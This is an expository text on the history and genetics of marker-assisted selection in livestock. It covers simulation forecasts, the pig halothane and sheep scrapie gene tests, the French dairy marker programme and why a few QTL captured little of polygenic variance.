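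The model can therefore give two newborn full brothers different estimates. Without a marker, the uncertainty about which allele a calf got from its sire is 0.5 times the variance of the allele effects. With the marker it falls to 0.18 times that variance, so the marker resolves 64% of the Mendelian sampling at the locus. For a QTL that explains a quarter of the genetic variance, this is 16% of all Mendelian sampling, a gain that requires the breeder to already know the effects of the parents' alleles exactly.

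Fernando and Grossman's method can include animals with incomplete marker data or none, which suited real herds. It requires the analyst to know the recombination rate and the variance due to the QTL, although Fernando and Grossman suggested estimating both from the same data. Each marked QTL also adds two equations per animal, so five loci in a population of a million animals would add ten million equations. This computing load limited breeders to a handful of regions, which they had to choose beforehand. Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001) later dropped that step in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*.

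### Forecasts for different traits

With these methods, researchers could simulate breeding programmes with and without markers, as Meuwissen and van Arendonk did for dairy cattle in 1992. They assumed that elite bulls would have many daughters with records, from which breeders could estimate the effects of each bull's marked segments and then follow those segments into his descendants. They expected part of the benefit to come from a shorter generation interval, since breeders could select young animals before they had records of their own if markers made the estimates for them accurate enough.

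In *The use of marker haplotypes in animal breeding schemes* (1996), Meuwissen and Goddard compared several kinds of trait. They simulated a closed nucleus, a small elite herd that breeds its own replacements, with 50 dams and 200 offspring in each generation. After five generations of ordinary BLUP selection, they selected for five more with or without markers. The marked QTL explained a third of the genetic variance, and a group of markers around it traced its alleles from parent to offspring 90% of the time.

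| When the breeder gets the record | Example | Extra gain in the first generation | Extra gain over five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | Growth rate | 8.8% | 2% |
| After selection | Fertility | 38% | 15% |
| After selection, females only | Milk yield | 38% | 21% |

The predicted benefit of markers differs greatly between growth and fertility because of selection within families. Without markers, a breeder who must choose animals before they have fertility records has only the parent average, which is the same for all full siblings. Markers can distinguish between full siblings, so the benefit grows with family size. With ten offspring per dam instead of four, the first-generation advantage for fertility rose from 38% to 45%.

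Markers increased gain the most for carcass traits. In the ordinary scheme, the breeder slaughtered a random half of each family to measure the meat and selected among the rest, so half of the candidates could not be used for breeding. Adding markers to this scheme increased the first-generation gain by 24%. If the breeder instead selected on markers before slaughter and measured the carcasses of the rejected animals, the increase was 64%.

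### What the forecasts took for granted

These forecasts were for programmes that had already found a large QTL. A third of the genetic variance is a lot for one locus; even *DGAT1* explained only 18% of the variance in milk yield among Grisart and colleagues' Dutch bulls. When Meuwissen and Goddard halved the variance due to the QTL, the 38% advantage fell to 16%, and halving the variance again reduced the advantage to 6%. The advantage shrank faster than the variance did because smaller effects are also harder to estimate.

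They also assumed that breeders had marker data on five earlier generations. With data only on the current animals, their parents and their grandparents, the first-generation advantage fell from 38% to 6% for traits like fertility and from 8.8% to 2.8% for traits like growth. A programme would therefore have to collect marker data for several generations before it could get the larger gains. Distance between the markers mattered much less. Even when the markers failed to trace the QTL in 40% of transmissions, the advantage for fertility was 22%.

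The simulated breeder also knew the variance due to the QTL exactly. As a check, Meuwissen and Goddard simulated a false QTL, which explained none of the genetic variance although the breeder believed it explained a third. Selection with markers then gained 14% less in the first generation than selection without them, the kind of loss Smith had feared.

Locating all the genes would not remove the problem. *What if we knew all the genes for a quantitative trait in hybrid crops* assumed that breeders had located every gene but still had to estimate the effects from field records. With 50 genes or more, the estimates became so imprecise that gene information improved selection by 10% at most, and it did harm as the number of known genes rose further. Better records improved the estimates but also improved ordinary selection, so the advantage of knowing the genes stayed small. The result comes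 from crops and from least-squares estimation, which, unlike BLUP, does not shrink uncertain effects towards zero.

The most optimistic assumption was that researchers would keep finding new QTL. As selection makes the good alleles at a locus more common, it uses up the genetic variance there, which is why the predicted advantage for growth fell from 8.8% in the first generation to 2% over five generations. Meuwissen and Goddard emphasised the first-generation figures because a programme that found a new QTL every generation could expect that advantage every time, but they thought the rate of discovery was difficult to predict. The use of markers in livestock was still limited when Dekkers and van der Werf reviewed it more than a decade later.

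### When early gain costs later gain

Gibson found in 1994 that simulated breeders who selected on a known locus, even knowing its effect exactly, could after enough generations end up with less total genetic gain than breeders who ignored it. *Genotype-assisted optimum contribution selection to maximize selection response* calls this the Gibson effect.

Dekkers and Settar give an example with an unusually large QTL. The good allele, Q, starts at a frequency of 10%, heritability due to the other genes is 0.25, and breeders keep the best 20% of animals in each generation. Selection on records alone also favours Q, because animals with Q perform better, but it gives differences at the QTL only a quarter of the weight that the marker index does. With the index, Q spreads faster and total gain is higher at first, but by generation 5 selection on records alone has produced more total gain.

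A breeder has only so many places for parents, so choosing a QQ animal with mediocre other genes can mean leaving out a qq animal with excellent ones. Progress in the other genes slows while Q is spreading and returns to full speed only when every animal is QQ. Selection on records also reaches that point, but takes longer. Both populations then have the same alleles at the QTL, but the one selected with markers has lost more progress in the other genes along the way and never recovers it.

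Dekkers and Settar's basic model assumes infinitely many other genes and an infinitely large population. In simulations with 250 males, 250 females and ten other genes, selection with markers made up most of its deficit relative to selection on records, because the population selected on records ran out of variance sooner. The population selected with markers was still slightly behind at generation 15 and had permanently lost a few more good alleles by chance.

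In *Optimizing selection for quantitative traits with information on an identified locus*, Dekkers and van Arendonk (1998) concluded that a fast spread of Q loses more gain in total than a slow one mainly because selection pressure is uneven. A locus contributes little variance when Q is rare or nearly universal, and about five times as much at a frequency of 50% as at 5%. An index with a constant weight therefore selects weakly on the locus at first, very strongly as Q becomes common, and then weakly again. Another suggested cause was that QQ animals are selected as parents with worse genes at other loci than qq animals, so Q becomes associated with inferior genes. The long-term loss remained when Dekkers and van Arendonk removed this association from their model.

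By a rough calculation, selecting unevenly on a locus across generations leaves less selection for the other genes. Keeping the best 20% of animals gives a selection intensity of 1.40, and when breeders divide it between the locus and the other genes, the squares of the two parts add up to about 1.40². Putting 0.7 on the locus in each of two generations leaves 1.21 for the other genes each time, or 2.42 in total. Putting 1.2 on the locus in one generation and 0.2 in the next puts the same total pressure on the locus but leaves only 0.72 and 1.39 for the other genes, or 2.11 in total.

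Dekkers and van Arendonk then looked for the weights that would give the most total gain by a chosen generation. They used optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for making a series of decisions when each one changes the options for the next. The best weight on the locus fell during the first half of the period and rose during the second. In the last generation it always equalled the full weight of the standard index, because there were no later generations whose gain it could reduce. These weights kept the selection pressure on the locus nearly constant.

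Their example was a more modest QTL, with a difference of half a phenotypic standard deviation between QQ and qq animals. Q started at a frequency of 5%, and the heritability for the other genes was 0.3. The table compares the two ways of using the locus against selection on records alone, in the model without the harmful association.

| Total gain after | Full weight on the locus | Optimised weights |
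|---|---|---|
| 5 generations | +7.9% | +8.3% |
| 10 generations | +0.4% | +2.6% |
| 15 generations | −1.8% | +0.3% |

Optimising the weights removed the long-term loss, but after 15 generations breeders who made the best use of the known locus were only 0.3% ahead of those who ignored it. The early advantage also shrank, to under 4%, once the model included the association between Q and inferior backgrounds.

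Few breeders plan that far ahead. Dekkers and van Arendonk regard even five generations as a long time for most livestock, and five generations of US Holstein sires, at seven years each, would take 35 years. Over five generations, giving the locus full weight was nearly as good as the optimum. Villanueva, Pong-Wong and colleagues, in *Potential benefit from using an identified major gene in BLUP evaluation*, also found that a breeder could keep the early benefit in the long term by optimising selection. Dekkers and van Arendonk cite two other simulation studies, of traits recorded in only one sex, such as milk yield. In both, selection with markers stayed ahead however many generations the researchers allowed, so the long-term penalty was least of a concern for milk yield, one of the main traits breeders wanted markers for.

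## What gene tests and marker programmes delivered

Most of these forecasts concerned polygenic traits and markers near a QTL. Selection was easier with the DNA tests that worked best in practice, because each detected a causal variant directly, and the variant's effect was so large that breeders wanted to remove or spread it as fast as they could. Pig breeders took up gene markers in the early 1990s, according to National Hog Farmer's *Genomic Selection Shows Promise in Swine Breeding* (2010). The best-known early test was for a mutation that killed pigs on the way to slaughter.

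### Removing the halothane allele from pigs

Some pigs die suddenly under stress, for example when farmers load them onto a lorry. Their muscles contract and stay contracted, and their body temperature climbs. Others survive but yield pale, soft meat that leaks water. The anaesthetic gas halothane triggers the same reaction, so the gene responsible is commonly called the halothane gene. *Evidence for and localization of proposed causative variants* describes the cause as a single mutation in *RYR1*, the gene for a channel that releases calcium inside muscle cells. Fujii and colleagues identified the mutation in 1991. It changes a C to a T at position 1843 of the coding sequence, which replaces arginine with cysteine at position 615 of the protein. *Preclinical model systems of ryanodine receptor 1-related myopathies and malignant hyperthermia* reviews a 2016 experiment in which stress-susceptible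 pigs also had more stillborn piglets.

A harmful allele can become common if it also produces a trait that breeders select for. Pigs with the halothane allele have leaner, more heavily muscled carcasses, so breeders who selected for lean meat also selected for the mutation.

Before 1991, breeders could detect the allele only by having young pigs inhale halothane and seeing which ones went stiff. This identified pigs with two copies, but most pigs with one copy did not stiffen. If 10% of the gene copies in a randomly mating herd are the harmful version, 1% of pigs have two copies and 18% have one, so the halothane test detects about one in 19 of the pigs that carry it. A breeder who culled every pig that stiffened would need ten generations to reduce the frequency from 10% to 5%. With a DNA test, a breeder could find all the carriers and eliminate the allele in one generation, or keep it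 in a single line of sires to produce leaner slaughter pigs.

US producers used the test to remove the allele from their herds. *A defect in dystrophin causes a novel porcine stress syndrome* reports that, in an early survey, half of the pigs that arrived dead or dying at American packing plants had at least one copy of the mutation. By 2006, the figure was about 5% of dead and non-ambulatory pigs. The two groups are defined slightly differently, and the figures don't show how many pigs died, but such a large drop is hard to explain unless the allele had become much rarer. The test removed this cause of the problem almost completely but had no effect on the others. Dead, injured and exhausted pigs still cost the US industry an estimated 50 million dollars or more a year, and many pigs with two normal copies of *RYR1* also react to halothane.

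### Breeding sheep that resist scrapie

Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep in which a misfolded form of the prion protein makes normal copies misfold too. Whether a sheep exposed to classical scrapie falls ill depends largely on its version of the protein, which the *PRNP* gene encodes. The amino acids at positions 136, 154 and 171 affect susceptibility, and geneticists name each allele by their one-letter codes. The ARR allele (alanine, arginine, arginine) gives the most resistance, while VRQ (valine, arginine, glutamine) makes sheep the most susceptible.

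Five common alleles combine into 15 genotypes. Britain's National Scrapie Plan, launched in 2001, sorted these genotypes into five classes.

| Class | Genotype | Resistance to classical scrapie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARR/ARR | Highest |
| 2 | ARR with AHQ, ARH or ARQ | High, but some lambs will inherit less |
| 3 | Any two of AHQ, ARH and ARQ | Low to moderate |
| 4 | ARR/VRQ | Low |
| 5 | VRQ with anything except ARR | Lowest |

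The plan concentrated on rams, since one ram sires many lambs. A class 1 ram passes ARR to every lamb. If ARR makes up 40% of the alleles in a flock's ewes and the farmer uses only class 1 rams, it makes up 70% in the lambs. If those lambs become the ewes, it makes up 85% in the next generation. National flocks changed more slowly because many farmers did not take part. ARR still became more common in Britain and in the Netherlands, which ran a similar programme, and classical scrapie declined in both countries. Breeding does not explain the whole decline, as the authorities also culled susceptible sheep in infected flocks. Breeding for ARR also did not prevent atypical scrapie, a separate form of the disease that occurs in ARR sheep too.

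The halothane and scrapie tests had two advantages over the markers in most QTL studies. In each case, one gene accounts for most of the difference between a healthy animal and a sick one, so a breeder needs to know little beyond the genotype. Because both tests are direct markers, a breeder could act on a single blood sample, without records on relatives or statistical analysis.

### Tests for litter size and beef quality

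Companies also sold tests for polygenic traits. Litter size in pigs was an attractive target because it has low heritability and breeders can record it only in sows. In 1996 Max Rothschild and colleagues reported a marker in the gene for the oestrogen receptor, through which oestrogen acts on the womb and other tissues. In lines descended partly from the Chinese Meishan, a very prolific breed, sows with two copies of the better allele had over one more piglet per litter than sows with none.

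Breeders soon used the marker commercially, but later studies disagreed about its effect. Some found a smaller advantage in European breeds, some found no difference, and a few found larger litters with the other allele. Two explanations are plausible, and both may be right. The marker lies in a non-coding part of the gene, and nobody had shown that it was the causal variant. If it was only in linkage disequilibrium with the causal variant, the association could be weak or reversed in a breed with a different history. Many of the studies were also too small. Litter size has a standard deviation of about 2.8 piglets, so with one litter per sow, a study needs roughly 500 sows of each of two genotypes to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a piglet. In *Marker assisted selection*, Visscher, van der Beek and Haley list litter size, coat colour and disease resistance among the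 traits for which breeders were already using markers. They say breeders did this in crosses and recently created lines, where markers and genes stay associated over long distances.

Beef producers could buy tests for tenderness and for marbling, the fat within the muscle that raises a carcass's grade. The National Beef Cattle Evaluation Consortium, a group of American universities, checked three of these tests in cattle that the companies had not used to develop them, and published the results in 2007. Two were tenderness tests based on variants in the genes for calpain, an enzyme that breaks down muscle protein as meat ages, and calpastatin, which inhibits it. The results clearly supported both tests, as steaks from cattle with the best genotypes took less force to cut. The third test, sold for marbling, had no significant association with marbling score. There was weak evidence of an association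 with carcass grade, mostly from one of its two markers.

Even a confirmed association was hard for ranchers to use in selection. They already had estimated breeding values for many traits, but Dekkers and van der Werf point out that most gene tests on the market did not fit into that system. A test might predict a trait that had no breeding values, and few of the animals in a national evaluation had been genotyped. Breeders therefore got the test result separately and had to decide how much weight to give it. The index of Lande and Thompson shows that the right weight depends on how much of the genetic variance the test explains, which a significant association does not establish.

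### The French dairy programme

French dairy breeders avoided this problem by including the markers in the breeding values from the start. *Implementation of marker-assisted selection in French dairy cattle* (Boichard, Fritz and colleagues, 2002) describes the design of their programme, which started at the end of 2000 in the Holstein, Normande and Montbéliarde breeds. The public research institute INRA, the genotyping laboratory LABOGENA and the breeding cooperatives' federation UNCEIA ran it for eight breeding companies.

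The companies were mostly trying to save money. The number of inseminations in the main dairy breeds had been falling for ten years, and with it the income that paid for progeny testing (Fritz, Colleau and colleagues, 2003, *Mise en place d'une sélection assistée par marqueurs*). If markers could show which young bulls were not worth testing, a company could test fewer and still make the same genetic progress. Markers could also help a company choose among the several calves that embryo transfer let it produce from one pair of elite parents.

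The loci came from a French granddaughter design with 1,554 bulls in 14 families, 169 markers and 24 traits. Most of the detected QTL explained 8% to 20% of the genetic variance in a trait, but the chromosome 14 locus, where *DGAT1* lies, explained about 50% of the variance in fat content. Boichard and colleagues chose 12 regions, later 14, each 5 to 30 cM long. Seven of the original 12 affected milk yield or composition, three mastitis resistance and two fertility, though some later descriptions list one region under more than one trait. Two to four microsatellites tracked each region, which meant at least 33 markers per animal in 2002 and 45 by 2005.

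Each trait had about three regions, which made it more likely that markers could distinguish between a bull's sons. Markers at a locus can do this only if the bull is Qq there. If a bull has a 40% chance of being Qq at any one locus, 60% of bulls would give the company no information about their sons with one locus, compared with about 22% with three. Boichard and colleagues expected this to matter to companies that had paid for genotyping.

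The locations of the QTL were so uncertain that a marker could easily be more than 10 cM from the gene. The programme therefore treated nearly all its markers as linkage equilibrium markers and estimated breeding values with an extended version of Fernando and Grossman's model. This was expensive because, to learn which marker alleles went with the better QTL alleles in a calf's family, the laboratory had to genotype the calf's parents, its male ancestors used in artificial insemination, up to 60 of its uncles and some of its sire's daughters. About half of the animals genotyped were such relatives rather than candidates for selection. INRA had kept a bank of bull semen since 1992, so DNA from the older males was easy to get.

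Each company paid for its own candidates, and all of them shared the cost of the relatives in proportion to the first inseminations they sold. INRA computed new breeding values every month. A company got results for its calves six to eight weeks after sending in blood, early enough to decide which ones to test. It received one overall value for each trait, and INRA kept the estimates for individual QTL confidential.

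LABOGENA genotyped 8,000 animals in 2001 and had reached nearly 18,000 after two and a half years. Over seven years the total passed 70,000.

### An early check on cows

The first evidence on whether the predictions were right came in 2003, when Fritz and colleagues tested them on 2,058 cows that had been genotyped as daughters of test bulls. These cows were a fair sample because no one had selected them on their markers. The researchers predicted each cow's breeding value as if she were a calf without records, then compared the predictions with the cows' actual performance within each sire's family.

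The table gives the slopes from this comparison. A slope of 1 means that cows predicted to give 100 kg more than their half-sisters did so on average, while a slope of 0 means that the predictions were useless within families.

| Trait | Montbéliarde | Normande | Holstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.21 |
| Fat content | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Protein content | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
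| Somatic cell count (a sign of mastitis) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

All 12 slopes are positive, which is encouraging, but 11 are below 1, which suggests the model exaggerated the differences between half-sisters. Fritz and colleagues thought the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the programme worked, and said companies should not reduce progeny testing until a better validation had given clear results.

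### Predictions and progeny tests for 899 bulls

More than four years pass between a calf's first marker-based prediction and the results from his daughters, so a proper test of the predictions had to wait. In the meantime, Guillaume, Fritz and colleagues (2008) forecast the programme's performance in *Estimation by simulation of the efficiency of the French marker-assisted selection program*. Earlier forecasts had used idealised, simulated herds. Guillaume and colleagues kept the programme's real pedigree, marker data and pattern of missing records, and simulated only the breeding values and the animals' performance. They assumed that the QTL tracked by the programme explained 35% to 60% of the genetic variance, depending on the trait. Because they had generated the true breeding values, they could measure the reliability of the predictions directly.

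The table shows the average reliability for young bulls under one year old, given the animals genotyped by April 2004 and by April 2006.

| Trait | 2004, pedigree and records only | 2004, with markers | 2006, pedigree and records only | 2006, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 0.294 | 0.327 | 0.313 | 0.361 |
| Fat yield | 0.281 | 0.296 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| Protein yield | 0.254 | 0.273 | 0.303 | 0.341 |
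| Fat content | 0.313 | 0.407 | 0.342 | 0.453 |
| Protein content | 0.214 | 0.301 | 0.342 | 0.418 |

For 2006, this works out to a rise in accuracy of 6% to 10% for the three yields and 11% to 15% for the two contents, and selection among calves would have been more effective by the same percentages. But even with markers, a calf's reliability for milk was 0.36, compared with about 0.88 from a progeny test with 100 daughters, so no company could have replaced progeny testing with these predictions.

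Markers helped more where the programme had better information on the sire. Among the 2004 candidates, markers raised the reliability for milk by 0.062 for those whose sires had at least 20 genotyped daughters and by 0.036 for the rest. For fat content, the gains were 0.172 and 0.115. Eleven of the 72 sires had that many genotyped daughters, and they had produced a fifth of the candidates. Between 2004 and 2006, the companies genotyped more of the candidates' dams and the laboratory replaced some markers with more informative ones. These changes probably explain most of the improvement over those two years.

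In *Correlations of marker-assisted breeding values with progeny-test breeding values* (2008), Guillaume, Fritz and colleagues studied 899 Holstein bulls whose daughters' first results arrived in 2007. They used the information available in April 2004 to compute each bull's breeding value with and without markers, then correlated both values with his daughters' later performance. Markers raised the correlation by 0.043 on average. The increase was largest for fat content (0.103) and close to zero for protein yield (0.001).

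The average increase in correlation, 0.043, was close to what the simulation predicted for the same date. Daughters' records contain chance variation that breeding values cannot predict, so improvements look smaller when measured against these records than against true breeding values. After adjusting for this, the simulated increases were 0.026 for milk yield, 0.011 for fat yield, 0.016 for protein yield, 0.073 for fat content and about 0.05 for protein content, an average of just over 0.035. The real results for protein yield and fat content were well within the spread of the 100 simulated runs. The simulated correlations without markers averaged 0.49. If the real ones were similar, markers improved the predictions by about 9%.

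The programme delivered roughly the modest improvement that had been realistically forecast. The improvement was greatest for fat content, where one gene explains much of the variance, and smallest for yields, which matter more to a farmer's income. Guillaume and colleagues stressed that the 899 bulls came from the programme's early and imperfect years, and expected later bulls to show more benefit.

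### What the programme was worth

*Genomic selection in French dairy cattle* (Boichard, Guillaume and colleagues, 2010), written by the people who had run the marker programme, describes the programme's efficiency as "rather limited". That efficiency was still enough for companies to send 15% fewer bulls to progeny testing, because they could choose the calves better. The savings more than paid for the genotyping.

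At Schaeffer's Canadian price of 50,000 dollars per bull, testing 425 bulls a year instead of 500 would save 3.75 million dollars. A scheme that genotyped 10,000 animals a year, the French target, would then at least break even if genotyping cost no more than 375 dollars per animal. This calculation is rough, since French prices and numbers of bulls will have been different, but it shows that a small improvement in prediction can pay for itself when testing each bull is so expensive.

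How companies used markers limited the genetic progress the markers could add. Joel Weller, one of the inventors of the granddaughter design, summarised the relevant simulations in a 2007 chapter. Meuwissen and van Arendonk had found that markers explaining a quarter of the genetic variance would add only 5% to yearly gain if breeders used them to refine evaluations of progeny-tested bulls, which were already accurate. The same markers would add 22% to 26% in elite herds that selected bulls without a progeny test. Spelman, Garrick and van Arendonk simulated an extreme case in which breeders knew every QTL. The extra gain stayed under 25% with ordinary progeny testing, but progress could reach 2.2 times the standard rate if breeders used young bulls widely without waiting for daughters. French companies used markers to decide which bulls to test but still waited for the daughters, because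 a reliability of 0.36 left them little choice.

### Germany, and a simpler use for markers

Weller's chapter names only one other country with a marker programme for dairy cattle, Germany, where Holstein breeders followed QTL on three chromosomes. In 2002 they genotyped 3,600 bulls to connect the families in the original mapping study with the bulls then in use, and after that they genotyped about 800 a year. A computing centre in Verden calculated the breeding values, and breeders used them to choose dams of bulls and to decide which young bulls to test.

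The German programme was smaller than the French one and cost less per decision it informed. It genotyped only bulls and their dams, and breeders already collected tissue from these animals to confirm parentage, so the extra cost was low and even a very small genetic gain would cover it. The programme also had less information, because it did not genotype daughters and had to infer from a bull's sons which of his alleles were better.

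Parentage testing was also a good use of markers. In Israel, Weller and colleagues genotyped 6,040 Holstein cows from 181 kibbutz herds and found that the recorded father was wrong for 11.7% of them, mostly because of mistakes by inseminators. Each error credits one bull with another bull's daughter and makes both bulls' evaluations less accurate. In simulations, checking the parentage of bull dams and of the daughters in progeny tests raised genetic gain by 4.3% compared with a scheme in which 10% of the recorded fathers were wrong. That is about as large as the 5% gain that Meuwissen and van Arendonk had predicted from adding QTL information to a standard progeny test. Weller considered parentage testing the most certain of the proposed uses of markers in dairy breeding, since it did not depend on having found a real QTL. Testing made economic sense if it cost no more than 15 US dollars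 per animal.

### Two verdicts on the period

Most people who looked back on marker-assisted selection were disappointed. By 2004, when Dekkers reviewed its commercial use, researchers had identified multiple genes and markers for both single-gene and quantitative traits. Three years later, Dekkers and van der Werf wrote that these discoveries had raised high expectations but that breeders had made limited use of them. They thought markers might increase genetic gain in a conventional breeding programme by perhaps 10% at most. The gain was limited partly because breeders select for many traits at once. If a marker makes meat quality easier to improve, they select more for meat quality and less for growth, so the total gain rises by less than a study of one trait would suggest.

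Later reviews were also critical. According to *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements*, the method fell short of what its supporters had first proposed, mainly because reliable markers for complex traits were hard to find. *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* also gives a figure of 10% and calls the impact on livestock breeding minimal, with exceptions such as the halothane gene in pigs and a gene in sheep that increases the number of lambs. Weller was more hopeful about the technology, but noted that the two causal variants known in dairy cattle were of little use to breeders. *DGAT1* involved a trade-off between fat and protein, and the better allele of *ABCG2* was already very common in all the major dairy populations, which left little room for selection.

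In Schaeffer's basic dairy scheme, which gains 117 kg of milk per cow a year, a 10% improvement would add about 12 kg a year. After ten years each cow would give about 120 kg more than she otherwise would have, which would be worth having across a national herd of millions. The 10% looks poor mainly when compared with the 38% or 64% that simulations had predicted for the most favourable cases, and with the two decades of mapping work.

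The French programme is the basis for a more favourable verdict. It made money, and its predictions were better than those from pedigree. When the same group later mapped QTL in 3,200 bulls with tens of thousands of markers, they confirmed every locus that the first programme had used. By then they had stored DNA from the country's bulls, a laboratory used to handling thousands of samples a year, a monthly evaluation that combined markers with national records, and an agreement among eight competing companies on how to share the costs. Patry and Ducrocq trace the French genomic evaluations that became official in 2009 to the consortium set up for marker-assisted selection.

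The change to genomic selection was more gradual in France than elsewhere. Boichard and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that experience had made them trust marker-assisted selection more than genomic selection, so when a chip with 54,001 markers became available, they used it to follow more QTL. Breeding companies received the new version from October 2008. It tracked 20 to 40 QTL per trait, each with a group of five neighbouring markers, and kept a separate term for all the other genes. Guillaume, Tarres and colleagues put the reliability for a young animal without records or offspring at close to 0.50. Companies had more than 20,000 candidates genotyped in the first year.

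Boichard and colleagues then relaxed the threshold for including a QTL until 200 to 300 per trait qualified, knowing that a larger proportion would be false positives. The predictions still improved strongly up to about 200 QTL per trait, when they were as good as those from any other method the group had tried.

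## Why a few loci captured too little of a polygenic trait

The French group's predictions kept improving until their model followed about 200 QTL per trait, whereas the original programme had followed about three. Most of the genetic variance apparently lay outside the regions that programme had chosen. If 100 unlinked loci with equal effects and equally common alleles affect a trait, and a breeder knows five of them perfectly, those five explain 5% of the variance in breeding value. A marker score based on them therefore has an accuracy of √0.05, or about 0.22. A single record of the animal's own performance is as accurate when heritability is only 0.05.

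The five loci would add little to a good pedigree. If a breeder knew both parents' breeding values exactly, the predicted breeding values of their offspring would have a reliability of 0.5. The five loci would explain 5% of the remaining genetic variance, raising accuracy from 0.71 to 0.72.

Marker-assisted selection is much more promising if effects are unequal and the breeder knows which five loci have the largest effects, so the case for it depended on how they were distributed.

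### How many loci, and how large

Hayes and Goddard (2001) made the first estimate of the distribution of QTL effects in farm animals, in *The distribution of the effects of genes affecting quantitative traits in livestock*. They collected 32 significant QTL from pig crosses, including the wild boar cross, and 50 from dairy studies, including the 1995 Holstein scan. They divided each effect by the phenotypic standard deviation of its trait so they could pool the traits. The published effects averaged 0.42 standard deviations in pigs and 0.32 in dairy cattle. These averages were too high, because the studies had reported only effects large enough to be significant.

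To correct for this, Hayes and Goddard modelled how QTL effects come to be published. They assumed that true effects follow a gamma distribution, which can describe effects of nearly equal size or many tiny effects and a few large ones. In their model, each study measures a true effect with some error and reports it only if the estimate exceeds a cut-off. They then searched for the gamma distribution that made the published results most probable. The average true effect was estimated at 0.13 standard deviations in pigs and 0.08 in dairy cattle.

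They also estimated that a dairy bull is Qq at about 10 loci for each trait. Under their assumptions about the breed's history, a bull is Qq at between 11% and 22% of the loci that vary in his breed, which implies 50 to 100 such loci in total.

This distribution of effects favored marker-assisted selection. In dairy cattle, the largest 17% of loci explained 90% of the genetic variance, so 8 to 17 loci would capture most of it. By a rough calculation from the fitted curve, the five largest of 100 loci would explain about 60% of the variance and give an accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.22 if all the effects were equal.

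Hayes and Goddard recognised that the encouraging result rested on weak data. No small QTL had reached significance, so the data contained almost no information about how many there were. The loci in their model produced about 30% less variance among a dairy bull's offspring than known heritabilities implied, which suggested that some were missing. Each published effect also belonged to a whole chromosome segment, which might contain several genes. Dekkers notes that such results depend heavily on assumptions about the effects that never reached significance. *The impact of genetic relationship information on genomic breeding values*, a study of German Holsteins, reports that Hayes and colleagues later estimated 100 to 200 loci, and that Goddard thought the real number was probably much higher because small effects escape detection.

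Larger studies supported Goddard. *Meta-analysis of genome wide association studies for the stature of cattle*, published in 2018 by Bouwman, Daetwyler and colleagues, examined the height of 58,265 cattle from 17 populations. A genome-wide association study tests variants one at a time for association with a trait. Bouwman and colleagues tested 25.4 million variants, most of which they had inferred by comparing each animal's markers with the full sequences of 1,147 others. They found significant variants in 163 regions. Together, the best variants from each region explained between 2.1% of the phenotypic variance in Limousins and 13.8% in Brown Swiss.

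Height should have been a favourable case, since it is easy to measure and highly heritable. In *Across-breed analyses of genome-wide association studies for stature and mammary gland morphology*, Watson, He and colleagues (2026) estimated its heritability at 0.61 to 0.73 in four breeds. If it is about 0.7, the 163 variants explain 3% of the genetic variance in the worst breed and about a fifth in the best, where the accuracy would be about 0.44. The most significant variant, near the gene *PLAG1*, explained 0.14% of the phenotypic variance in Angus cattle and 0.2% in Herefords. None of the others explained more than 1%.

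The same variants were much better at predicting differences between breeds. In seven breeds outside the original analysis, they accounted for 80% of the variation in average height. Breeders who want taller or shorter cattle shift allele frequencies at many loci in the same direction, so a sample of those loci can indicate the total shift. Within a breed, each animal has a mixture of tall and short alleles, and its alleles at the sampled loci say little about those at the others.

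Results for milk are similar. In *Sequence-based GWAS in 180,000 German Holstein cattle reveals new candidate variants*, Križanac, Reimer and colleagues (2025) analysed about 17 million variants in 180,217 cows. For each trait, they listed candidate variants and made a shorter list of those with at least a 5% probability of being causal.

| Trait | Variants on short list | Genetic variance explained | Variants on full list | Genetic variance explained |
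|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 178 | 11.5% | 4,277 | 31.3% |
| Fat yield | 104 | 7.7% | 1,035 | 16.6% |
| Protein yield | 68 | 3.9% | 1,122 | 10.3% |

The short lists correspond to accuracies of 0.34, 0.28 and 0.20. They are far better than lists of random variants, as 178 random variants explained only 0.13% of the variance in milk yield. The shares of variance are approximate. Križanac and colleagues estimated them in a quarter of the cows they had used to find the variants, which could make them too high. They also fitted ordinary chip markers in the same model, which could make the shares too low because those markers may have absorbed some of the variance.

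Watson and colleagues divided heritability among the chromosomes in 57,863 cows and found that longer chromosomes generally explained more of it, as one would expect if the loci were spread across the genome. Exceptions included a short chromosome with a large effect on height in Brown Swiss.

The spread of effects across many loci was probably the main reason for the small gains, at least for yields. Breeders could not have gained much from loci that explained a tenth of the variance, even with perfect estimates of their effects. Milk fat content was an exception because of *DGAT1*.

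### Why significant effects look too large

A QTL entered a breeding programme because its estimated effect had passed a threshold, and an estimate can pass partly by luck. Suppose that one allele truly raises a trait by 0.10 standard deviations and that a study measures this with a standard error of 0.05. About 800 animals with one record each would give that precision if the two alleles were equally common. If the researchers accept only estimates more than three standard errors above zero, the estimate has to exceed 0.15. This is one standard error above the true value, so about 16% of studies would detect the locus. The average estimate in those studies would be

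0.10 + 0.05 × 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 0.18

where 0.159 is the share of a normal distribution more than one standard deviation above its mean, and 0.242 is the height of the curve at that point. None of these studies could get the effect right, because the true value is below the threshold.

Geneticists call this overestimation of QTL effects the winner's curse or the Beavis effect. *Determinants of QTL Mapping Power in the Realized Collaborative Cross*, a paper on mapping in mice, describes it as most pronounced in studies of fewer than 100 animals.

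The error is greater for variance, which depends on the square of the effect. If all 100 loci in the earlier example had a true effect of 0.10, the study would detect about 16 of them. Those 16 would explain 16% of the genetic variance, but based on their estimated effects they would seem to explain half. A breeder who used the inflated figure in Lande and Thompson's index would give the marker score too much weight and the animal's own record too little. The French predictions, which exaggerated the differences between half-sisters in most of the early checks, may have had this problem.

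Hayes and Goddard used their fitted curves to estimate how far published effects were from the true effects. They also allowed for most segments having no effect. If a scan tests 100 segments and a bull is Qq at 10 loci, about 90 of the segments have no effect in his family.

| Published effect (standard deviations) | Standard error | Overestimate, dairy cattle | Overestimate, pigs |
|---|---|---|---|
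| 0.4 | 0.1 | 22% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 55% | 70% |

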